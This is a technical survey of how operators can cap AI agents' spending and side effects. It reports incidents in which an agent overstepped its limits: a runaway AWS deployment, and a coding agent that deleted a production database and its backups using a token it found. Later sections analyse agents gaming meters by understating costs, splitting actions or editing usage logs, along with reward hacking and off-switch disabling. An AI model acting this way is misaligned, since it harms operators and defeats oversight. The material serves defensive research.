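An incident from May 2026 gives a rate for the formula. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent planned five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then submitted its setup template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole system. The bill came to $6,531.30. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

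The operator's own account is available only second-hand. Lan Tian (2026), a member of the network, says in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. According to Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, the operator explained on the network's code site that "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to the members gave the amount and asked for donations. Kelly adds that outsiders can't check these messages because they are behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. AWS later cut the bill by 71 percent to $1,894, though the servers' running time hadn't changed.

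The original bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. The peak rate was probably higher because the agent kept adding copies, so the figures below probably underestimate the maximum. They assume that shutting everything down takes ten minutes.

| What the enforcer watches | Reporting delay | Exposure at $272 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server launches, with an alert after five minutes | 5 minutes | $68 |
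| AWS Budgets, if its data is fresh at each update | 12 hours | $3,300 |
| Billing data that refreshes once a day | 24 hours | $6,600 |
| AWS Budgets, if its data is a day old | 36 hours | $9,800 |

The 12-hour figure comes from AWS's *Managing your costs with AWS Budgets*, which describes updates as typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The billing data behind those updates refreshes at least once a day, so a charge that just misses one refresh can wait a day for the next, then up to 12 hours for AWS Budgets to pick it up. That total of 36 hours is not a guaranteed maximum, since AWS's *Exploring your data using Cost Explorer* notes that some data can take longer than 24 hours. An operator therefore can't base a hard limit on these figures alone.

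The spending rate is often easier to change than the metering delay. To keep exposure to $100 with a 36-hour delay, the operator would have to limit the agent to about $2.76 an hour. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account rules that forbid expensive server types. The operator also needs to limit the number of servers, because an agent that keeps duplicating its setup can run up a large bill even if each server is small.

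The rate in the formula has to be the fastest spending rate that the agent's credentials allow, which may be far above its normal rate. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in model calls in one day. The agency had meant to use a cheap model, but its keys worked for every model AWS offered.

A provider's rate limits help cap spending, but less tightly than they seem to. Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows a customer in the lowest standard tier 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.1, which comes to $10 a minute at the model's ordinary prices. But input read from the cache doesn't count toward the input limit, so an agent that made the permitted 4,000 requests a minute, each rereading a 200,000-token history for 5 cents, would spend another $200 a minute. The operator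 can lower the limits for a workspace, and a cap of 20 requests a minute would reduce that $200 to $1.

### How current caps behave

Spending caps that stop use, rather than send a warning, became much more common in 2026. The software company Torii counts five such caps from large AI and cloud vendors between June 18 and August 26, including hard limits that OpenAI restored to its API on July 22. Google Cloud announced spend caps on July 28, and AWS announced spend limits on September 16.

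The caps differ most in how quickly they act and who pays for spending over the limit. The table draws on AWS's page on spend limits, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Microsoft's *Create and manage budgets* and *Azure spending limit*, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, and Anthropic's page on rate limits.

| Control | What does it do? | How late can it act? | What continues? | Who pays the excess? |
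|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | Stops a whole project | No figure given | Storage of the project's data, for 90 days | Apparently AWS |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Stops new use of one service in one project | Minutes for AI services, possibly over a day for others | Requests in progress, rented servers, storage, fixed commitments | The customer |
| Azure budget | Only warns | About 48 hours | Everything | The customer |
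| Azure spending limit | Disables services once the included credit runs out | No figure given | Storage of data | No explicit rule |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses API requests | "Not instantaneous" | A small amount of extra use | Apparently the customer |
| Anthropic API limit | Refuses API requests | No figure given | Some use that a workspace limit doesn't cover | No explicit rule |

AWS describes its limit as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month, before tax. It also mentions usage "that was not charged" when it explains how to restart a paused project, which suggests that it doesn't bill customers for usage beyond the limit. If so, the limit is a hard cap on what the customer pays, even if the meter records usage late. AWS has so far released the feature to only some customers.

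AWS also offers optional controls that act before a project reaches its limit. AWS can block new resources about seven days before the date it forecasts the project will reach the limit, pause idle resources five days before, and shut down the most expensive ones four days before. This schedule suits a bill that grows slowly. An agent spending $272 an hour would reach a $200 limit in 44 minutes, so the controls would help only if AWS revised its forecast within that time.

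Google can enforce caps on AI services quickly because it adds up estimated costs at list prices instead of waiting for the bill. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises enforcement "within minutes". For the Gemini API, the delay is about ten minutes, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, which also describes a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, the delay would add $100, which the customer would owe. For a customer with discounts, a cap based on list prices can stop work before the real bill reaches the limit.

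Google's caps cover only the Gemini API, its agent platform and two services for running code, so they would not have stopped the agent on DN42, which rented ordinary servers. Once someone lifts a cap by hand, it stays off for the rest of that month unless the customer raises the amount.

Azure's ordinary budgets notify the customer but don't stop anything. Cost data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours, and Microsoft checks it against the budget every 24 hours. A charge could therefore go unnoticed for about two days, and at $272 an hour, two days of charges come to roughly $13,000. Azure's spending limit does disable services, but customers on pay-as-you-go pricing can't use it.

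OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed its hard limits. Customers reported much larger overruns under its earlier controls. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a software engineer wrote that an agent kept spending after a prepaid balance ran out because OpenAI's billing system was slow to update. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another customer reported spending $1,800 under a $1,000 cap. Each report is one customer's account, and both predate the limits OpenAI introduced in July.

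With Anthropic, an operator has to check which use a limit covers. A limit on an organization's default workspace may not count or stop sessions of Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, but the limit on the whole organization applies to them. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that, for team subscriptions, the system checks the limit before each request and counts the tokens afterward, so the last request can exceed the limit.

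Some suppliers with slow meters absorb the charges above a customer's limit. In *Can Cursor charge more than the spend limit ($20) after it’s reached?*, a customer of the programming tool Cursor recalled going over a limit because the system updated too slowly, and said Cursor covered the difference.

### Should hard caps be the default?

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues that every service with usage-based prices should, by default, cut customers off at a set amount. Agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and a warning email sent at midnight won't help someone who is asleep. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for later charges.

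A cap can take down a working service. An online shop that suddenly becomes popular may reach its limit on its busiest day of the year. An attacker could also shut the shop down by sending it enough traffic to reach the cap. Willison expects that most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Some would not, and OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. AWS designed its limits mainly for experiments and recommends them for production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

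Pausing a project can cause lasting damage. AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. One of its optional early controls can delete a customized model, which the customer then has to retrain.

Much of this conflict goes away if the agent has its own account or project, as InfoQ recommends, because a cap there stops the agent and leaves the shop running. The choice is harder when the agent is itself the service, for example when it answers customers' questions. Suppose a false alarm would cost the business $4,000 in lost sales and a runaway agent would cost it $10,000. A hard cap then saves money on average if there are more than four runaways for every ten false alarms. A business that has made this estimate can reasonably remove the cap. Most new customers haven't made it, which is a good reason to give them the cap by default.

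### Leaving a margin for the delay

Google advises customers to set a cap slightly below their true limit, and the exposure formula gives the margin. Suppose the true limit is $200, the agent can spend at most $2 a minute, and the cap can take ten minutes to take effect. The agent could spend $20 during that delay. If requests already in progress could add another $5, the operator should set the cap at $175. If the agent rents servers, the operator should also subtract what they will cost until someone deletes them.

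A faster meter would shrink the $25 margin, which the agent can never use, but it may cost money. Snowflake's *Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) describes how customers of its data platform can refresh their budgets every hour in exchange for higher computing charges. An operator would gain only if shrinking the margin is worth more than the extra charges.

For model calls, an enforcer that keeps its own ledger of reservations avoids most of the metering delay, and the provider's cap has to catch only what the enforcer missed.

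### Checking the ledger against the invoice

A local ledger can drift from the bill, so the operator has to compare them regularly. For each attempt, the ledger should record the request's identifier, the time, the model, the number of tokens of each kind, and the price that the enforcer applied. With only a running total, the operator could see that the ledger and the bill disagree but couldn't find out why.

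Recent billing data is often incomplete. Vantage, a company that tracks cloud costs, hides the latest two days by default for this reason. According to one answer in *Discrepancy In Amortized Cost Results*, a thread on AWS's support forum, the bill is final around the third of the following month. Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness* notes that some discounts arrive days or weeks after the month ends. A daily comparison with billing data can catch large errors early, but the operator needs a second one after the invoice is final.

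Suppose the budget is $100. The ledger shows $80 in settled costs and holds another $6 for canceled replies of unknown cost. If the bill shows $89, at least $3 is unexplained. The operator should deduct that $3 from the remaining budget immediately, then look for the cause. If the bill shows $83, the canceled replies seem to have cost only $3, but the enforcer should keep holding the other $3 until the invoice is final, in case a late charge arrives.

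The pattern of the difference often indicates the cause. An outdated price makes every charge for one model wrong by the same percentage. Unrecorded retries and calls that bypassed the enforcer appear as extra requests on the bill, if the provider lists requests separately. A forgotten server adds a steady amount every hour, including hours when the agent did nothing. Rounding produces many tiny differences, none larger than the provider's rounding unit.

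A perfect match between the usage reports and the invoice can't confirm Khan's assumption that the provider reports usage truthfully, because the provider produces both. The operator can independently count the visible text but not the hidden reasoning.

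## Can side effects be given a budget?

A spending cap limits harm only if harmful actions are expensive. Many actions that can cause harm, such as sending an email or deleting a record, are usually free or nearly free, so an agent can do serious damage while staying far below its cap. Operators can set hard limits on some effects by counting them. Limiting an agent's total impact is much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it beforehand or measure it afterward.

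On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The same request deleted the backups stored with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

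The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch when it deleted a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which the company hadn't realized could be used to delete volumes. Some of these details come from the agent's own account, which may be unreliable. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

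A spending cap would not have stopped that request, and neither would a limit on the number of calls, because one call was enough.

### Counting effects

An enforcer can count some side effects, such as emails, payments or database changes. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may make at most 20 production writes. The admission rule works better here than for money, because each write uses exactly one unit of the budget and the enforcer never has to reserve too much. If the reply to a write is lost, the enforcer still counts the unit as used, as with an uncertain payment.

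The count is a hard limit only if every write to the database has to pass through one gateway. The PocketOS agent found a token that gave it another route to the database. An operator who relies on a count therefore has to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach or restrict what they allow.

The operator also has to choose what to count. One email can go to a mailing list of 5,000 people, and one request can delete a whole storage volume, so counting recipients and records gets closer to the possible harm than counting requests does. But a request to delete all inactive customers could delete 10 records or 10,000, and the enforcer can't tell which from the request alone. Many databases can solve this with a transaction, which makes a set of changes provisionally and then either confirms or cancels all of them. The enforcer can count the changed records before confirming. If an agent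 may change 100 records and has already changed 60, the enforcer cancels a request that would change 55 more.

Zhu and Wang give each resource its own budget, and by default an agent can't exchange one for another. For example, an agent might be allowed 20 writes, five emails and no deletions. If the budgets were combined, an agent that had sent no emails could use its email allowance to delete something.

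### What a count misses

An agent can stay within its budget and still do the wrong thing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two of Alice's emails have that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. If it guesses, it uses one email from its budget whether the guess is right or wrong.

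The test compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes that the user had authorized:

unauthorized changes = changes made − changes authorized.

Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and half of those runs had effects visible outside the organization. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was 38.8 percent on the ambiguous tasks, although the models had instructions to ask when a request was unclear. Even on unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. Every task contained a deliberate trap, so the rates in ordinary office work are probably lower.

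This subtraction can measure side effects, but only after someone lists the authorized changes. That is practical for a test with 201 prepared tasks, but for an agent that handles new requests all day, writing the list could take as long as doing the work.

The subtraction also ignores severity, so a needless comment on a ticket counts as much as a deleted customer database. An operator could assign points, such as 1 for a comment and 50 for a deletion, but deleting one customer database may matter more than deleting a thousand temporary files. The points would have to depend on what the agent deletes and who needs it.

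### Measuring what the agent makes impossible

Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for a general measure of impact that wouldn't need a price for every object. Their main idea was to measure how much an action reduces what can still be done afterward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the actual state of the world, *s*, with a baseline state, *s*′, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Their measure is

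*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ max(reach(*s*′, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0).

The sum covers all *n* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, reach(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. In another version, states that take longer to reach get lower values. The measure is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

A room has four possible states if the agent can stand at either end and a vase can be intact or broken. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the vase while crossing the room, it can never again reach the two states with an intact vase, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. If it walks around the vase, *d* is 0.

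This measure would make a poor budget. With several vases, breaking the first rules out half of all states, breaking the second rules out half of the remainder, and so on. The penalties of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on never add up to 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 could break every vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but then people again have to decide how much each thing matters.

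Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and asks how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less. Let *Q*ᵢ(∅) be the same figure if it did nothing for one step. Then

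penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

reward − λ × penalty / Σ *Q*ᵢ(∅),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for freeing disk space and has two extra goals, producing a sales report and looking up old orders. Each extra goal is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting old logs lowers one of them to 9, so the penalty is 1 out of 20, or 0.05. Deleting the database lowers both to 0, so the penalty is 20 out of 20, or 1. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, deleting the logs is worth 0.97 and deleting the database is worth 0.33, so the agent deletes the logs.

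But if there were no logs to delete, the agent would delete the database, because 0.33 is better than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. The penalty discourages harm but doesn't forbid it. A hard limit would require an enforcer outside the agent to add up the penalties and refuse any action that took the total past a cap.

### Compared with what?

Both measures depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline can encourage strange behavior. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people are making. In a simulated restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

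If the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. After collecting the reward, it put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in the baseline and an intact vase therefore counted as a deviation.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoids both problems, but it can miss later effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can disable its own off-switch at either of two moments. Waiting at the first moment makes little difference, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second. Their formula therefore assigns disabling the switch a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would assign 250 at the settings they used. They fix this by simulating several steps ahead.

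Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is negligible compared with a crash. Stopping could similarly cause harm if an agent is halfway through moving a company's data.

Both teams tested their methods in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues' full method passed all five of their tests, even with randomly chosen extra goals. Relative reachability in its original form failed two of them. Versions that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch increases what the agent can do, so Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well. The planning agents in their tests had a perfect model of the simulation, and exact relative reachability needs a calculation for every pair of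 states. An agent working with a company's email and databases has no such model and can't do that calculation.

### An impact penalty for language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the second penalty to language-model agents. Several smaller models score each action the agent is considering, along with a cautious alternative. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, so nobody has to calculate *Q*. The system raises λ after a violation and lowers it slightly after a safe step.

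In one text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them, each for a different concern, such as honesty or harm. Without the penalty, the violation rate was 21.5 percent and the average reward was 54. With a target of 10 percent, the rate was 10.9 percent and the reward was 49. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent and the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35 that the agent earned by always choosing the safest action.

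Overman and Bayati prove that the violation rate approaches the target over a long run if the cautious alternative is always safe. A 5 percent target allows about five violations in 100 steps, which might be tolerable for rude remarks but not for deleted databases. They acknowledge that the method is not well suited to rare catastrophes. In the game, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 also judged whether an action was a violation, so the judge could miss the same problems as the agent.

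### Why estimates and meters of harm are weak

A company can correct its record of an agent's spending when the invoice arrives, but it never receives a similar accounting of most harm the agent does. If an agent emails a customer the wrong price, the company may learn of it weeks later, when the customer insists on paying that price, or it may never learn why the customer left.

An agent can also cause side effects through other people. Suppose it emails a colleague that the old archive is no longer needed, and the colleague deletes it. The gateway records one email. If the operator counts whatever people do in response against the agent's budget, there is no upper bound on how much of the budget any email could use. If the operator counts only the email, the agent can cause unlimited damage through its colleagues without using any of its deletion budget.

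Harms also don't add up the way costs do. Deleting one of two copies of a file does little harm as long as the other copy remains. If two agents each delete a different copy, both will estimate the harm as close to zero, but together they will destroy the file. The reservation rule needs an upper bound that holds whatever else is running, so each deletion would have to be charged as if it destroyed the last copy.

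Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together within a single task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the staff channel. Together, these steps can expose the key.

### Charging a reserve for each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from insurance to put a budget on harm. An insurer sets money aside for each risk it accepts, and Chen's enforcer does the same for each action. It sorts actions into seven classes by what they do, and each class has a safe default for when the budget can't cover an action.

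| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | List the tables | Run it, no charge |
| Add | Insert a row | Run it, no charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Run it, no charge |
| Modify | Update a row | Work out the change without applying it |
| Destroy | Delete a table | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Issue a large refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

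The enforcer then works in three stages. In the *quote* stage, it estimates how much more loss the action could cause than its safe default, then adds a safety margin to get the reserve. In the *bind* stage, it checks that the reserve fits the remaining budget, deducts it in the same step and issues a token for that one action. In the *commit* stage, the software that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action and the relevant data haven't changed since the quote. The agent never holds the database password, so it can't act without a token.

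Unlike the reservations for model calls, this reserve is never returned. Returning the unused part would require a trustworthy figure for the actual loss, and when the loss is harm, that figure usually comes late or not at all. In one test, the reserve for deleting a table was about 6,359, and the actual loss was 1,350. An agent with a budget of 10,000 could delete one such table but not two, even though the two losses would total only 2,700.

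Chen's guarantee is probabilistic and rests on the union bound. If each of 100 actions has at most a 0.05 percent chance of causing a loss above its reserve, there is at least a 95 percent chance that total losses never exceed total reserves. An operator who set each reserve at the highest past loss would need records of 1,999 comparable actions to support that 0.05 percent. Few companies have that many records of an action such as deleting a production table. Chen has not yet tested whether losses exceed reserves this rarely on data that the estimator hadn't seen.

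The guarantee also covers only extra loss compared with the safe default. For the three classes of action that don't count against the budget, the safe default is the action itself, so their extra loss is zero by definition, even when an agent adds a harmful row to a database.

Chen tested the system with recorded database actions, a refund simulator with five scenarios, and published records of retail and airline agents. In a replay of 360 database runs, the budget essentially either blocked deletion or allowed it. No destructive action went through at a budget of 6,250, but 53.3 percent of the runs included one at 6,500.

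Three models also worked on a live database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. At a budget of 500, the enforcer prevented the loss in all 30 runs across two tasks. This was guaranteed because the harmful actions required reserves above 5,000. At 6,500, each of the two GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five. The enforcer allowed these deletions, as designed, because the reserve fit within the budget. The loss figures came from a loss model written for the test, so the results don't show that the reserves would cover real losses.

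Misclassified actions get the wrong reserve. In an early version, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons needed none. A command to delete a table, sent through a general-purpose database tool, needed a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000. Chen fixed the first case by adding up payments to the same customer and the second by reading the command itself, though the second fix covers only the command patterns in the test.

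### Dry runs and staging

An operator who can't measure harm can still make it less likely or easier to repair. A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. It suits effects inside a system the operator controls, because software can list the records that an update would alter. The data may change before the real run, so the enforcer has to check that it hasn't, as Chen's enforcer does. A dry run of an email can show the text and the recipients but not how they will react.

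Staging holds back an agent's effects until the enforcer has checked the whole task. Cordon changes files in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all. This lets it catch the secret key, which a check on each step would miss. On 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Cordon can undo only local changes, so it can't recall a message it has sent.

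Staging doesn't work when the agent needs a real answer to continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats effects differently according to whether they can be undone. In its example, an agent booking a trip reserves the flight and the hotel immediately, because it needs the confirmations and can cancel later. The system holds the confirmation email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and discards the email.

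In a test with 500 emails that should have been sent and 500 that shouldn't, Atomix sent only the 500 it should have. This result depends on someone labeling email as irreversible and on every email passing through Atomix. If a developer labels an irreversible action as reversible, Atomix performs it immediately.

### Undoing and asking

Canceling the hotel may incur a fee, so even a reversible action can need money from the closing reserve. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an undo is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing, and that it may not reverse every consequence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's change may also disturb what the others have built on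 it. Support for undoing changes is still rare; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found it in only 27 of 435 works.

PocketOS had backups, which should have made the deletion reversible, but the agent's request deleted them too. An operator should therefore count an action as reversible only if the agent can't also destroy the means of reversing it. For a database, this requires keeping a backup under an account the agent can't access and occasionally testing that the backup can be restored.

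An operator can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. A person can judge severity, which a count doesn't measure, and recognize that deleting one table matters more than deleting a thousand temporary files. But a person's attention is also limited. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to check properly, checking takes more than three hours, and the person will probably start approving requests without reading them. Dry runs and staging make approval more practical because the person can review one list of proposed changes at the end of a task. Counts can also reduce the number of requests. For example, an operator might let an agent email five customers a day on its own, but require approval for any further emails and for every deletion of production data.

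## Could an agent exploit the gap between estimate and meter?

If an enforcer counts only messages, an email to a mailing list of 5,000 people counts as one. An agent might send such an email by accident, or it might come to favor actions whose effects the enforcer doesn't count.

The reservation proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so an agent can exceed the limit only where one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because an estimate is too low or a charge never reaches the meter. How far it goes over depends on how often it happens to run into such a gap or, if it seeks them out, on the largest one it can find.

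Suppose an enforcer's price list is right except for one search tool, which costs five times its listed price. If an agent uses its full $100 budget and a tenth of its recorded spending goes to searches, it will actually spend $140. If all of its recorded spending goes to searches, it will actually spend $500, and the enforcer's records will still show $100.

### Where the gaps are

If an enforcer relies on the agent's own estimates, the agent can get an action admitted by understating its cost. With 5 cents left in the budget, the enforcer would admit a call that the agent estimates at 4 cents but block the same call at 10 cents. However, if a parent agent divides its budget by asking each child how much it needs, a child gets more by overstating.

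A limit on one resource can also push an agent toward another that counts less against its budget, or not at all. For example, the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained to save steps made more tool calls in each step. They had been told to combine actions, but an operator paying per call would have saved proportionally less than the reduction in steps. Each of these agents managed only one kind of resource at a time.

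An agent can get around a threshold by splitting an action if the enforcer checks each action separately. Chen's early enforcer, for example, set a reserve for a $500 refund but not for ten $50 coupons. Rounding can have the same effect. A meter that rounds each charge down to a whole cent records a thousand calls at 0.9 cents each as free, although they cost $9 in total. Reservation adds every action to one total, so an agent gains nothing by splitting an action unless the rules exempt small actions or the meter records them as zero.

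An agent may be able to interfere with the meter. If it can edit the usage log or change the program that times its work, it can lower its recorded usage without using fewer resources.

### Error, training or strategy?

An agent can underestimate its costs without intending to exploit the gap. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use even though nobody used the predictions to admit or refuse work. Lin and colleagues found that leading models were consistently over-optimistic about what they could still finish.

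Training can favor spending that the meter doesn't record. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely. Suppose the reward falls as recorded cost rises. One way of solving a task costs $1.00, all of it recorded. Another costs $1.20, but 40 cents of that goes to a service the meter doesn't cover, so the recorded cost is 80 cents. Training will favor the second way although it costs more, even if the model has no information about the meter.

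An agent acts strategically if it chooses an action because of the gap between estimated and metered cost, and would choose differently if the gap were closed. Researchers can distinguish this from other causes of the same behavior by changing the circumstances, such as by closing the gap, and checking whether the behavior changes.

| Change | If the cause is error | If it is training | If it is strategy |
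|---|---|---|---|
| A low figure stops helping the agent | No change | Little change at first | The low figures stop |
| The agent learns of a gap that was absent from its training | No change | Little change | The agent starts to use it |
| Developers retrain the model with an accurate meter | Little change | The habit fades | The agent may look for other gaps |

These are expectations rather than results, and the causes can combine. For example, training could teach a model to look for gaps generally, and the model could then do so deliberately.

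The record of a single run is seldom enough to determine whether an agent was gaming its task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which agents often wrote code to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted this as gaming because it looked like a habit from training, even though it gained the agents nothing. On another task, models used operations the instructions prohibited, and METR couldn't tell whether they had learned to do so or had just forgotten the instructions.

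A model's stated reasons are also uneven evidence, because some models reveal far more than others. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, therefore judges intent from actions, and counts an exploit as deliberate only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves show its purpose. This separates deliberate exploits from accidents, but it can't separate a trained habit from a plan.

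*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training, and linked gaming to the one whose later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Ethereum's underpriced operations

Ethereum has had to enforce resource limits against people trying to get around them. Its computers run programs that strangers submit, and it measures the work in units called gas. Perez and Livshits explain in *Broken Metre* that a transaction costs 21,000 gas plus a listed amount for each instruction. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result needs three loading instructions at 3 gas each, a multiplication at 5 and a storage operation at 20,000. With the initial 21,000, the transaction costs 41,014 gas.

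The sender sets a maximum amount of gas in advance and chooses a price per unit. The program stops if it exceeds that maximum, but the sender still pays for the work done. According to *GASOL* (2019), which presents a tool for analyzing these programs, requiring payment up front is meant to prevent senders from making other people's computers do worthless work. The tool can calculate an upper bound on a program's gas, much as static analysis bounds running time. A sender who allows more than that bound knows that the program won't run out.

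The machine can check the price of each instruction before running it, so gas is a hard limit on what the sender pays. But the network also used gas to limit the work its computers had to do, and that limit depended on the prices being right.

In September 2016, an attacker flooded the network with transactions that repeatedly used an underpriced instruction. The instruction looks up the size of another program and cost only 20 gas, although it could require a slow read from disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reports that a transaction could cause about 50,000 disk reads and that checking a block (a batch of transactions) could take 20 to 60 seconds. Block production fell to between a third and a half of its normal rate but never stopped. According to Perez and Livshits, 1,500 of these instructions cost less than a cent, so 50,000 would have cost less than about 33 cents.

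A second attack used a free instruction that deletes a program and sends its money elsewhere. The attacker used it to create huge numbers of accounts cheaply, which filled the computers' memory. The network enforced every gas limit correctly, but resource use still grew far beyond what the limits were meant to allow.

The Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced new gas charges that would better match the computing work involved. The charge for the lookup rose from 20 gas to 700 and the charge for the deletion from zero to 5,000, with an extra charge for creating an account. At the new rate, 50,000 lookups would take 35 million gas, three and a half times what a block could hold even in early 2020.

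Perez and Livshits later measured how well gas matched real resource use. After the repricing, its correlation with new storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, but its correlation with processor time stayed at about 0.5. Division used the same gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Some large programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they needed was already in memory, so no fixed price could be right in both cases.

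They then used software to search for programs that took the most time for the least gas. The programs it found were on average more than 100 times slower than typical ones. One block of 9.9 million gas took about 93 seconds to run, while Ethereum's original target of one microsecond per unit of gas implies about 10 seconds. An ordinary mix of programs would rarely have been nearly that slow.

Prices can also become wrong without an attack. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) said it had to raise the price of looking up stored data as the data grew. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) found that the mix of resources that programs use varies over time and between networks, so measuring them all in a single unit leads to overuse of some resources and underuse of others.

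A token budget has the same weakness. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an evaluation of agents that build cheaper tools to replace themselves, gives each run 5 million tokens, with output counting double and cached input counting a tenth. At the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, using the whole budget would cost $12.50 if every token were cached input, $50 if ordinary input and $125 if output. The bill can therefore vary tenfold even though the weighted count is limited exactly.

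### Meters that checked only at intervals

An older precedent comes from operating systems, many of which used to measure processor time by checking every few milliseconds which program was running and attributing the whole interval to it. For most programs the errors roughly cancel out, but if a program is never running at the moment of the check, the system records no time for it and attributes the time it used to another program.

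*Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) showed that an ordinary program could take almost any share of the processor while monitoring tools reported its use as zero. Six of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler examined were vulnerable. The exception, Mac OS X, was safe only because it used a different kind of timer, chosen for reasons unrelated to the attack.

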